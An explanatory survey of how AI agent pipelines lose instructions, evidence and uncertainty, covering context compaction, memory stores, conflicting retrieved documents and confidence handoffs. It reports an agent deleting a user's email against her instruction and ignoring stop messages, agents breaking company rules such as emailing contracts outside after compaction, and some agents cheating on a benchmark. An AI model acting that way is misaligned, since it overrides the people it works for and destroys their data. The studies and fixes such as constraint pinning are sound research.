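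In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent had begun deleting her email against her instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a model act on a user's behalf. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. She messaged it several times to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down.

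The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation that an instruction was lost to Yue herself, and lists one news report. A lost instruction would explain only part of what happened, because the agent kept issuing commands after she told it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the case in an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running on the model gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted emails after compaction in 30 of 100 sessions, and never did so before compaction.

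The rule was still in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions suggest that the summaries did more than omit a rule. In the session Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

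### Experiments on dropped rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules with seven models. One rule forbids sending email outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the user asks for something the rule prohibits, such as forwarding a contract to an outside lawyer. Code, rather than a model, checks whether the agent's final action broke the rule.

No model broke a rule when it could see the whole conversation, but after one compaction, models did so in 30% of episodes. Each of these rates is based on 189 episodes, since the experiment's 1,323 episodes were divided among seven conditions. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the violation rate was 47%, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the protection the rules had given.

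Several further tests suggest that the missing rule caused the violations. In a sample of 81 compacted episodes, three judging models voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was zero in the 18 episodes where it did and 40% in the other 63. Length alone did not seem to cause violations, at least for GLM-5.1, which never broke a rule in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary returned the rate to zero.

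Which model wrote the summary also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke the five organisation-specific rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An agent may therefore seem to respect rules because its summariser is careful, and it could break them more often if a developer switches to a cheaper summariser.

Violations of company-specific rules, such as the email restriction, rose by 50 percentage points after compaction. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points, presumably because the models had learned in training to refuse such requests but had not learned individual companies' rules.

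The 30% figure depends on how short the summary is, and Chen set a tight limit. When the limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. The rule's location can matter too. Every model followed a rule placed in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses exclude from compaction. A method that always kept the oldest turn also prevented violations, but only because the rule happened to be in that turn.

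### Why task scores barely change

Losing so much in compaction could make agents worse at their tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on three long benchmarks, which required them to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch or train small language models. They triggered compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. When the trigger was 160,000 tokens, the OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run.

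Earlier compaction barely changed scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper-reproduction benchmark with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came later. Results on the model-training benchmark varied too much to show whether the timing had an effect.

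Salle and colleagues attribute this stability to the way such benchmarks work. The goal is fixed, no user intervenes, and the agent's progress is saved in files. If a summary omits that progress, the agent can check the files, but it can't recover a rule from them if the rule appeared only in the conversation.

The program-building benchmark had three such rules: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the 10th omitted 1.93 and the 30th omitted 2.65. The loss builds up because each new summary starts from the previous one. Rules were lost even though the prompt called for "constraints, or preferences that should persist". Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents cheated on this benchmark, but they began before the first compaction,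 so lost rules can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues then extracted 269 instructions that real users had given before a compaction in 44 recorded coding sessions. A judging model marked which instructions were still in the next summary.

| Type of instruction | Dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |
| All instructions | 19% |

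The summaries dropped instructions on how to work about six times as often as they dropped product requirements. With a different judging model, the measured overall loss was 24.5%, so the exact rates are uncertain. The study did not track what happened next, and some of the missing instructions may no longer have been needed.

Wang and colleagues found heavier losses than these, with only 17% of inserted rules surviving on average. Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues usually placed a single rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated material, and mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries. In the other study, real users gave instructions about the work they were doing, and more than a third of those instructions described the product itself. Still, when Wang and colleagues tested 126 rules that occurred naturally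 in software projects, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. In both studies, instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

To keep summarising from deleting rules, the harness can copy each rule into a protected list, leave that list out of compaction, and put it back into the prompt word for word afterwards. Chen calls this *constraint pinning*. In the main experiment, it brought violations back to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule stayed in the uncompacted conversation.

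Pinning a rule depends on recognising it. Chen's method requires a rule that the harness can quote, so it does not cover expectations the user never spelled out. Wang and colleagues automated recognition with a small model that reads only the user's messages and adds any rule it finds to a list. It listed between 90% and 95% of the inserted rules. In a two-option test of whether a model would then follow the rule, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93% and 96%.

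Both methods work better than asking for a more careful summary. Wang and colleagues also tried a summarising prompt that targeted such rules, but it kept fewer than 40% of them in long chats.

A list of rules would not have preserved the hoist notice, though, because "The limit is 400 kg" is a fact, not a rule. When the harness compacts the conversation, nobody may know yet that a later question will depend on it.

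### Stores that keep the source text

The same problem arises in agent memory systems, which store past conversations for a model to use weeks later. Many of them have a language model condense each conversation into notes. In *EdgeMem*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) audited 27 wrong answers from such systems. Some occurred because the search missed a good note, and others because the notes had dropped or shifted a date, or lost a fact or a qualification.

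One question was what beer a certain bar serves. The conversations mentioned a "great stout" and, separately, "good lager at McGee's". A system called CAM dropped both "McGee's" and "lager" while building its summaries, and discarded the entry that had contained them. It then answered "stout and light beers". Another system had correctly noted that a man called Nate had a new dog, Max, but its search selected no notes, and it replied that the conversation did not mention this. A better search could have fixed the second failure but not the first, because CAM no longer stored the mention of lager.

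Cui and colleagues' alternative, EdgeMem, stores every turn of the conversation unchanged. It indexes the turns by date, by shared names and words, and by session, and passes at most 18 of them to the answering model. When all systems used the same answering prompt, EdgeMem scored 61.0 on a strict measure of correctness, against 58.7 for the best of six rivals. When each system used its own prompt, the top three scored too close together to rank. The saving in computation is clearer, because EdgeMem builds its store without any language-model calls, while the rivals used between 460,000 and 11.8 million tokens to build theirs. These tests used ten synthetic conversations, and Cui and colleagues chose the audited failures from competing systems.

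When instructed to answer only from the retrieved turns, the model declined 28% of the questions whose answers were in the conversations. The same instruction made it better at refusing questions with a false premise, and it refused 92.6% of them. With the same retrieved turns, a looser prompt raised the score on answerable questions by about eight points, so not all of those refusals were due to missing text.

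Keeping the source does not ensure that an agent will consult it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction and including the file's location in the summary. This improved no model's score beyond the margin of error, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the paper-reproduction benchmark. The agents could already find facts about the task in their working files. To recover a rule that the summary had dropped, they would have had to search the saved conversation for it, and nothing in the summary indicated that they should.

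## Why does an answer omit evidence that the model has read?

Suppose the hoist notice gets through every earlier stage. The reranker ranks it third, the harness includes it in full, and the answering model receives one document that lowers the limit to 400 kg along with four that give 500 kg. The model can still answer "500 kg" and omit the notice.

Including evidence in the prompt usually helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The answering model that Hua and colleagues tested sometimes got a question wrong even with the evidence in its prompt, and they had not specifically looked for questions whose sources disagreed.

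### What should an answer do with a conflict?

A model may omit evidence from its answer because the evidence conflicts with other documents in the prompt or with what the model learned in training, as when a news page names a new minister but the model's training data named the old one. Developers can see a conflict between documents in a log of the run, because both texts are in the prompt. To find a conflict with what the model learned in training, they have to ask the question again without the documents and compare the two answers.

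A good answer doesn't have to mention every conflict. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts search results into five types by how the documents relate to each other, and sets a different rule for answers in each type. The last column of the table gives the number of test questions of each type.

| Relation between documents | Example question | What a good answer does | Questions |
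|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answers directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combines the partial answers without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research results | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Reports the disagreement and summarises each side neutrally | 115 |
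| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Gives the newest figure, and may mention older ones | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignores the false source | 5 |

The hoist notice is a case of outdated information, so "400 kg" would be a good answer even without the old figure. "Sources give either 500 kg or 400 kg" would not be a good answer, because it presents an old value and its replacement as rival claims. For a safety limit, though, mentioning the old figure would be sensible, since the technician may own one of the old manuals.

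### How often models follow these rules

Cattan and colleagues took 458 questions from collections likely to produce disagreement and gave models an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators labelled every question independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. Because the questions came from these collections, the counts in the table do not show how common each type is on the web.

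With an ordinary prompt, models followed the rule for the type of conflict in 59.4% to 68.3% of answers, as graded by a model that agreed with human graders on 89 of 100 examples. On questions with a single correct answer, 87% to 92% of responses contained it. So the models usually found the right fact but often handled the other documents badly.

Conflicting opinions were by far the hardest type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, followed the rule on only 36.2% of them. In a sample of its failures, it either gave only one viewpoint or heavily favoured one side. When the documents agreed or some were merely out of date, it tended to express unnecessary doubt.

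Given the same documents, the same model scored much higher on conflicting opinions (73.3%) when it had to name the type of conflict before it answered. It could evidently detect most of these disagreements, but had left many of them out because it wasn't prompted to look for them. Telling it the correct type raised the score to 87.9%. On outdated information and misinformation, naming the type first made almost no difference (74.2% to 75.8%), presumably because the model still had to identify which document was right.

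In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by mixing several problems in one prompt. Their test set, RAMDocs, has 500 questions about ambiguous names. If a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, a good answer gives 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and leaves out 1998, a false date the researchers planted in another document. The average question has 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant.

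A response counted as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false ones. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B was correct on 32.6% of questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen2.5 72B on 20.6%. Another method gave each document to a separate copy of the model, let the copies debate for up to three rounds, and used a further call to combine their answers. This raised the scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%, respectively.

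These scores don't measure how often a model omitted something, because an answer that includes one false date fails just as one that leaves out a birth year does. Wang and colleagues isolated omission better in a smaller experiment. They took 200 questions with two valid answers and no false documents, kept one document supporting one answer, and raised the number supporting the other from one to three. With the ordinary prompt, the score fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model suppressing the answer with less support. The hoist notice, outnumbered four to one, would be at a similar disadvantage inside the prompt.

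### Newer methods for handling conflict

The models in both of those studies are now old, so their scores are best read as 2025 baselines. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that compares the retrieved documents in pairs to find conflicts before the model writes. A small classifier settles about three-quarters of the pairs without a call to a language model. The system then handles each conflict according to its type. It scores the sources on qualities such as authority and recency for a factual dispute, puts the latest source first when a fact has changed over time, and presents all sides when opinions differ.

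On ConflictQA, a set of questions where the evidence contradicts what models tend to remember, the system correctly answered 68.9%, compared with 49.2% for an ordinary RAG pipeline. A single prompt that asked the model to identify and classify conflicts before answering reached 63.1%, which is about 14 of the 20 points gained. GPT-4o-mini produced all of these answers, and GPT-4o judged them, slightly favouring the system's structured format.

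In one of their ablations, they removed only the notes that tell the user about a conflict. Correctness fell by just 1.3 points, but a transparency score on a five-point scale fell from 4.35 to 1.42. A pipeline can therefore detect a conflict, resolve it correctly and not tell the user, with little effect on its accuracy score.

When documents conflict with the model's memory, *ConflictRAG* always follows the documents. This is correct if a fact has changed since training, but not if the document is false. In a test by Wang, Prasad and colleagues that included planted false documents, GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% from memory alone and 21.0% with the documents.

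Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, try to weigh retrieved documents against the model's own knowledge. One encoder measures whether the question and a document share a topic, and another measures whether they are factually consistent. The system also estimates whether the model could answer unaided, and converts all three measures into learned inputs placed before the prompt. Compared with prompting alone, this reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points. The model also got better at using documents to fill gaps in its knowledge. The tests used small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, so the size of the benefit for current large models is uncertain.

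### Research agents gather more than they report

A research agent may read dozens of pages before it writes an answer. It has to leave most of that material out, which makes it harder to tell which omissions weaken the answer.

In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what an agent retrieves reaches its report. They built trees of linked facts from Wikipedia and turned each link into a yes-or-no criterion, which the agent never sees. For a question about the origins of roguelike video games, one criterion is whether the report says that the 1980 game *Rogue* gave the genre its name, a fact one link away from the topic. Another, three links away, is whether it says that programmers moved *Hack*, a game inspired by *Rogue*, to other computers.

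Researchers tested seven models on 24 questions and applied the same criteria to the retrieved material and the finished reports. Of the criteria that the retrieved material fully covered, 47.0% were not fully covered in the reports. The table shows the percentage of these criteria that each model's reports still fully covered.

| Model | All criteria | One link away | Three links away |
|---|---|---|---|
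| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.6 | 88.1 | 45.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.5 | 89.8 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.7 | 74.7 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.2 | 52.0 | 84.1 | 30.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7 | 66.5 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 36.4 | 66.3 | 16.0 |

Better retrieval did not ensure a better report. Qwen3.7 Plus retrieved material that covered more of the main research directions than Qwen3.8 Max did (52.9 against 49.4 on the benchmark's breadth score), but its reports covered far fewer of them (33.8 against 44.4).

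Not all of the 47% is harmful. A history of roguelikes can be excellent without mentioning where *Hack* ran, and some of the benchmark's questions explicitly include an instruction not to list everything. The missing facts near the topic are more worrying, and the models dropped between 10% and 34% of the ones they had retrieved. The criteria also count a partly covered fact as uncovered, and they do not distinguish facts that contradict the report's conclusions from other facts.

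Omissions are easier to judge in an investigation, where each finding needs evidence. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents reconstruct simulated cyberattacks from computer logs and cite the records behind each step. With all the logs available, 70.1% of the attackers' actions required at least two records as evidence. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, and another that process 4312 was a web server. Both are needed to show that the web server created the file.

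They counted an action as supported if a sufficient set of records was present, and applied this rule to the available logs, to the results of the agent's searches and to the citations in its report. If *N* is the number of actions in the attack, *R* the number that the logs can support, *O* the number that the search results support and *K* the number that the citations support, then

*K*/*N* = (*R*/*N*) × (*O*/*R*) × (*K*/*O*).

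The last factor, *K*/*O*, measures loss between reading and reporting. On average across eleven models, the searches returned enough evidence for 44.3% of the supportable actions, but the citations supported only 25.0%. The ratio of these averages gives a rough *K*/*O* of 56%. The agent program mattered as well as the model. With the same model, Codex found evidence for more actions than Ref-ReAct, a simpler program, but Ref-ReAct kept more of what it found and produced better-supported reports.

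Wang and colleagues also reran each investigation without the network logs, keeping only the logs from individual machines. The share of actions with adequate citations barely moved, from 27.5% to 25.9%, but many of the supported actions were different. Of the actions that the first reports had supported, 35.5% lost their support in the second, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence for them.

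In 72.7% of these losses, the second run's searches had not returned a complete set of records. In the other 27.3%, the searches had returned a complete set, but the report did not cite it. This second kind of loss affected roughly one in ten of the actions that the first reports supported (0.355 × 0.273). It made up 55.6% of losses in another comparison, where older logs had expired at different times, so the balance between search failures and reporting failures appears to depend on the conditions.

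These counts are based on record identifiers, and a search can return a record that the model does not take in. An agent may also describe an action correctly but cite the wrong record, or mention the action only under "uncertainties", where it doesn't count toward the score. To check that the omissions were real, Wang and colleagues read one run closely and confirmed that the agent had received complete evidence for five actions that its report did not adequately support. The main comparisons cover ten of the benchmark's 56 attack scenarios.

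### A wrong answer after the refuting records

In the investigations, agents mostly left out evidence that would have supported a finding. *DRNoise* (2026) describes cases where the omitted evidence contradicted the answer.

The benchmark has 100 tasks. In one, the agent must say which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but the agent can work out that it is Brindle Components by combining certificates, shipping schedules and arrival records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The experimenters then add a short trade-press review that names Orison Fabrication instead, and change nothing else.

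That one document sharply reduced accuracy. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.7% to 1.0%. In most of the new errors, the models gave the planted answer. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a single run with a different agent program, so the effect is not limited to one program.

In every run with the false review, GPT-5.4 also retrieved at least one of the true records. But it stopped searching earlier, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It switched from the right answer to the planted one in 68 tasks, and it had retrieved a full set of records in only ten of them. Many of these failures may therefore have occurred because the agent never looked for some of the evidence.

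*DRNoise* separates the two possibilities with a formula. Let *r* be the probability that the agent finds a refutation of the false answer before it stops. Let *δ*₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer without having found a refutation, and *δ*₁ the probability that it does so after finding one. The overall probability of the false answer is

*d* = (1 − *r*)*δ*₀ + *rδ*₁.

In an invented example with *r* = 0.4, *δ*₀ = 0.95 and *δ*₁ = 0.5, the agent gives the false answer 77% of the time. If it always used the refutations it found, *δ*₁ would be zero, but it would still give the false answer 57% of the time because it usually stops too soon.

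The experimenters did not estimate *δ*₁, but they read three runs in detail. In one, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence to settle the question. In the other two, the agent gave the planted answer after its searches had returned records refuting that answer. One of these two was the supplier task, in which the records were also sufficient to identify Brindle Components. The experimenters hand-picked the three runs and say that they do not indicate how common each pattern is. The runs establish only that an agent can receive a decisive refutation and still give the refuted answer.

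### Telling the explanations apart

The answering model might leave out the hoist notice for at least four reasons. It may have missed the notice among the other text, treated it as unreliable, or dropped it to keep the answer short. Or, in an agent, it may have reached the 500 kg figure several steps earlier and kept using it. The final answer looks the same in each case, so a developer cannot identify the reason from a log of what the model read. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because its reply is newly generated text that may not describe what happened. To find the reason, the developer has to change one thing at a time and rerun the step.

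| Possible reason | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | Ask first whether any document gives a different limit | The notice now appears in the answer |
| Judged unreliable | Keep the wording but change the stated source | The answer changes with the source |
| Dropped for brevity | Allow a longer answer | The notice returns as a further detail |
| Overridden by earlier reasoning | Give the same documents to a fresh call | The fresh call uses the notice |

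It also helps to withhold the notice, or to replace it with one that confirms 500 kg, much as *CUE-R* edits one piece of evidence at a time. If the answer and its stated confidence stay the same in all three versions, the notice probably had no influence. If the model writes "500 kg" each time but expresses less confidence when the real notice is present, it detected the conflict but left it out of its answer.

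The experiments above provide some evidence on each reason. The increase from 36.2% to 73.3% when Gemini 2.5 Flash first had to name the type of conflict is the clearest sign that models overlook disagreements they can find. It doesn't show whether the model had detected them without the extra step, because that step may have changed how the model selected what to report as well as what it detected.

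A document's source affects how much weight the model gives it. When *DRNoise* presented the false claim as an anonymous, hedged forum post instead of a trade review, GPT-5.4 adopted it on 54.3% of the tasks it had previously solved, down from 84.0%. Presenting it as an official audit report made little difference (82.7%). These trials varied only the false document's source. Testing whether agents discount the true records would require varying their sources too.

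Research reports omit some evidence because they are short. Huang and colleagues reran their seven models on 24 questions with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank from about 2,250 words to 1,200, and their overall coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. But length doesn't explain all the omissions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports were nearly the same length but covered only 38.1%, and Qwen3.7 Plus's coverage fell slightly even though its reports got longer.

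The influence of earlier reasoning is the hardest to isolate. A proper test would give all the documents an agent had retrieved by the end of a run to a new call of the same model, then compare the two answers. *DRNoise* runs a similar test, but it also changes the documents.

### Writing the answer in a fresh call

If earlier reasoning is part of the problem, a natural remedy is to exclude it from the final step. The agent searches as usual, and the harness then starts a new call with only the question and the source text, leaving out the agent's notes, plans and draft conclusions.

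The best evidence for this comes from GPT-5.4 on the *DRNoise* tasks. When the model did its own searching in a collection that included the false review, it answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly in the run used for comparison. When the experimenters put all the true records for a task into its prompt along with the false review, it answered 91 correctly. Without the review, it answered all 100. The model could clearly weigh the records against the review once they were all in its prompt.

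A real pipeline would gain less, because it could give the fresh call only what the agent had found. GPT-5.4 retrieved a full set of records in 16 of its 100 runs with the false review. A fresh call might still answer correctly in more than 16, because in the runs without the review GPT-5.4 found a full set in 45 but answered correctly in 81, presumably by combining parts of the two sets. From these results, the benefit of a fresh call that reads only the agent's documents could be anywhere from very small to large.

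Instructions to the agent also recovered much of the loss, possibly because they affected the search as well as the answer. A general reminder to verify evidence raised accuracy from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two specific instructions to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67 and 64. But whoever wrote those instructions knew what the trap was, and a developer usually would not.

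A fresh call also loses information, because the source text does not include the rules a user gave during the conversation, the results of the agent's calculations, or its reasons for rejecting a source. The harness would have to pass these on separately, and could easily reintroduce the agent's conclusion in doing so. Restricting the model to the supplied text can also make it too cautious, as happened with EdgeMem.

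Earlier reasoning cannot explain every omission. In the tests by Cattan and colleagues and on RAMDocs, the ordinary prompts already gave the model the question and the documents in a single call, with no search history to mislead it. Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed to represent the disagreement properly on nearly two-thirds of the questions with conflicting opinions. For such questions, a fresh call should first have the model identify what the documents disagree about. This step would probably help less in the hoist case, because the model also has to recognise that the notice replaces the older figure. A publication date next to each document would help it recognise this, if the harness includes one.

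## Why does doubt inside the pipeline not reach the answer?

In the hoist example, the pipeline left out a doubt as well as a document. It didn't tell the technician that the verifier's score had barely cleared the threshold. Doubts are harder to trace than documents because many exist only as probabilities inside a component and never appear as text in a log.

Most handoffs between components require one definite output. A search engine needs a query, and a database tool needs a value in each field. A component may assign similar probabilities to several options, but it passes on only the one it selects.

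### A near-tie and a firm choice look the same

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the handoff as a function Φ. Before the handoff, a component has a probability distribution *π* over the outputs it could produce. Φ picks one of them, usually the most probable. In the paper's example, an agent chooses among three search queries.

| State of the agent | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
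|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm choice | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

The search engine receives the same text in both cases. Shi and colleagues measure the loss with entropy,

*H*(*π*) = −Σ *π*(*y*) log *π*(*y*),

which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the firm choice has an entropy of 0.33 bits and the near-tie 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three options. After the handoff, both are zero.

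No later component can recover the difference from the query alone, since any score it computes from the same text will be the same. In practice, later components usually also have the question and the search results, and poor results may be a reason to doubt the query. But the agent can't tell from poor results that Query 2 was nearly as probable, so they don't help it choose what to search for next.

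### Summing over documents

The original retrieval-augmented model avoided this problem at one handoff. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) had the answering model read each retrieved document separately, then averaged the results using the retriever's weights. For a question *x*, an answer *y* and documents *z*,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), summed over *z*.

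Suppose that the retriever gives one document a weight of 0.6 and another 0.4. The model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it reads the first document and 0.1 when it reads the second. Then

*p*(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

A pipeline that keeps only the first document gives A a probability of 0.9, while the other method gives it 0.58, which is close to a coin toss. Both methods choose A, so an accuracy test would show no difference between them.

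Many current pipelines put all the surviving passages into one prompt. This lets the model compare them with each other, which the sum did not allow, but the prompt usually leaves out the retriever's weights.

Even with the sum, the hoist answer would have been wrong. Suppose the notice is one of five documents with equal weights, and the model repeats the figure in whichever document it reads. The sum then gives 500 kg, the wrong figure, a probability of 0.8 and 400 kg a probability of 0.2. Relevance weights don't show which document is right. Still, a 20% chance that the safe load is lower would be a good reason to check the load again.

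Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, apply similar reasoning to agents that make a series of decisions. They divide the uncertainty at each step into a part that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed and a part inherited from those decisions. With a single earlier decision *z*, this is

*H*(*y* | *x*) = *H*(*y* | *z*, *x*) + *I*(*y*; *z* | *x*).

The last term is the mutual information, the average amount by which learning *z* reduces uncertainty about *y*. In the two-document example, if the answer is either A or not A, the total uncertainty is 0.98 bits. Once the document is fixed, the split is 90–10 whichever document it is, which leaves 0.47 bits. The other 0.51 bits are the mutual information and come from the choice of document. Measuring the model's uncertainty after giving it only the first document would yield 0.47 bits, even if the retriever had been 99%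 sure of that document.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean following every possible sequence of decisions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. UProp instead samples some complete runs. At each step, it also draws several alternative decisions and uses the differences among them to estimate how much uncertainty the next step inherits.

Duan and colleagues compared UProp with methods that measure the uncertainty of each step separately and then combine the results. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. UProp improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11%, but it requires running the model many times per question.

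### Confidence laundering

When one component hands off an uncertain decision in a tidy form, such as a complete tool call or a fluent sentence, later components can treat it as more reliable than it was. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*.

One of their examples is the question of where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. A search step might report only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The component that writes the answer then has no information that would lead it to ask which composer the user meant.

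Shi and colleagues tested how well different handoffs preserve uncertainty. They had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several sources. The model wrote a web search query, read the results and answered. They repeated this 20 times per question and grouped answers with the same meaning. They then calculated each question's *semantic entropy*, −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and counted questions above a cutoff as uncertain.

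A second component then had to predict whether the first had been uncertain. It always received the final answer, and sometimes also a signal of uncertainty, called a *carrier*.

| What the second component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
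| Answer and data from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The model's uncertainty was hard to judge from its answer alone. The official difficulty labels would not have helped either, because the model was uncertain about as often on easy questions (78%) as on medium (82%) and hard ones (77%).

Those shares also make the accuracy column hard to interpret, so AUROC is the more informative measure here. The shares average 79%, so if the same cutoff applied in both analyses, a component that always guessed "uncertain" would have matched the written description.

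Shi and colleagues conclude that a single score is too lossy a carrier, but this experiment can't establish that. They defined "uncertain" by applying a cutoff to one number, the semantic entropy. Passing on that number would have separated the two groups perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. The low result for the numerical score therefore reflects the particular score they used. (Semantic entropy would have been an expensive replacement, since it took 20 runs per question.)

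The test also measured whether the second component could detect uncertainty, not whether its answers improved. The labels came from disagreement among the model's own answers, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. In a separate comparison, an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every downstream model tested.

### Is a single score enough?

The pipeline should probably pass on more than a score. A score of 0.55 for the hoist answer could mean that two documents conflict, in which case the pipeline should compare their dates. It could also mean that no document covers this model of hoist and the pipeline should search again, or that the question is ambiguous and it should ask the technician. The score also doesn't show whether the rival figure is 400 kg or 4,000 kg.

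*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, tested this more directly by splitting each task between a source and a receiver. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the source read the first third of the passage. The receiver then read the other two thirds, one after the other, and could learn about the first third only from the source.

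The LProp method passes on a list of possible answers. Each has a weight, *w*ᵢ, and 64 numbers derived from the source's hidden states. In the simplest version, new evidence changes the weights by

new *w*ᵢ ∝ *w*ᵢ × exp(*ρ*ᵢ),

where *ρ*ᵢ is an adjustment that a small trained network computes from the new evidence and the stored numbers. In one recorded case, a multiple-choice statistics question, the source gave the wrong answer D a weight of 0.92 and the right answer B only 0.05. After the receiver read a worked derivation, B rose to 0.77, and after it read a check of that derivation, B reached 0.87. Shi and colleagues chose this case afterwards as an illustration.

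They also tried handoffs that carried less. The table gives the number of correct answers with the model Qwen3-8B.

| Handoff | BoolQ (1,000 questions) | StrategyQA (480) | MMLU mathematics (314) | HotpotQA (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source's initial answers | 709 | 313 | 281 | 245 |
| Probabilities only | 781 | 320 | 282 | 242 |
| Text summary of up to 128 tokens | 825 | 352 | 285 | 254 |
| Full LProp | 840 | 361 | 287 | 263 |

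BoolQ and StrategyQA have only two possible answers, so "probabilities only" amounts to a single score, since a probability of 0.7 for "yes" means 0.3 for "no". With that score, the receiver gained 72 correct answers on BoolQ and 7 on StrategyQA, compared with 131 and 48 for full LProp. This is much better evidence that a single score is not enough.

This comparison is weaker evidence that the missing information has to travel as hidden states. The short text summary achieved most of the gain on three of the four benchmarks, and half of it on HotpotQA. On BoolQ it trailed full LProp by 1.5 percentage points, which is less than the 95% margin of about 2.3 points either way on LProp's score in the main experiment. The text also summarised the source's private evidence, so its advantage over the probabilities may have come from those facts rather than from a fuller account of the doubt.

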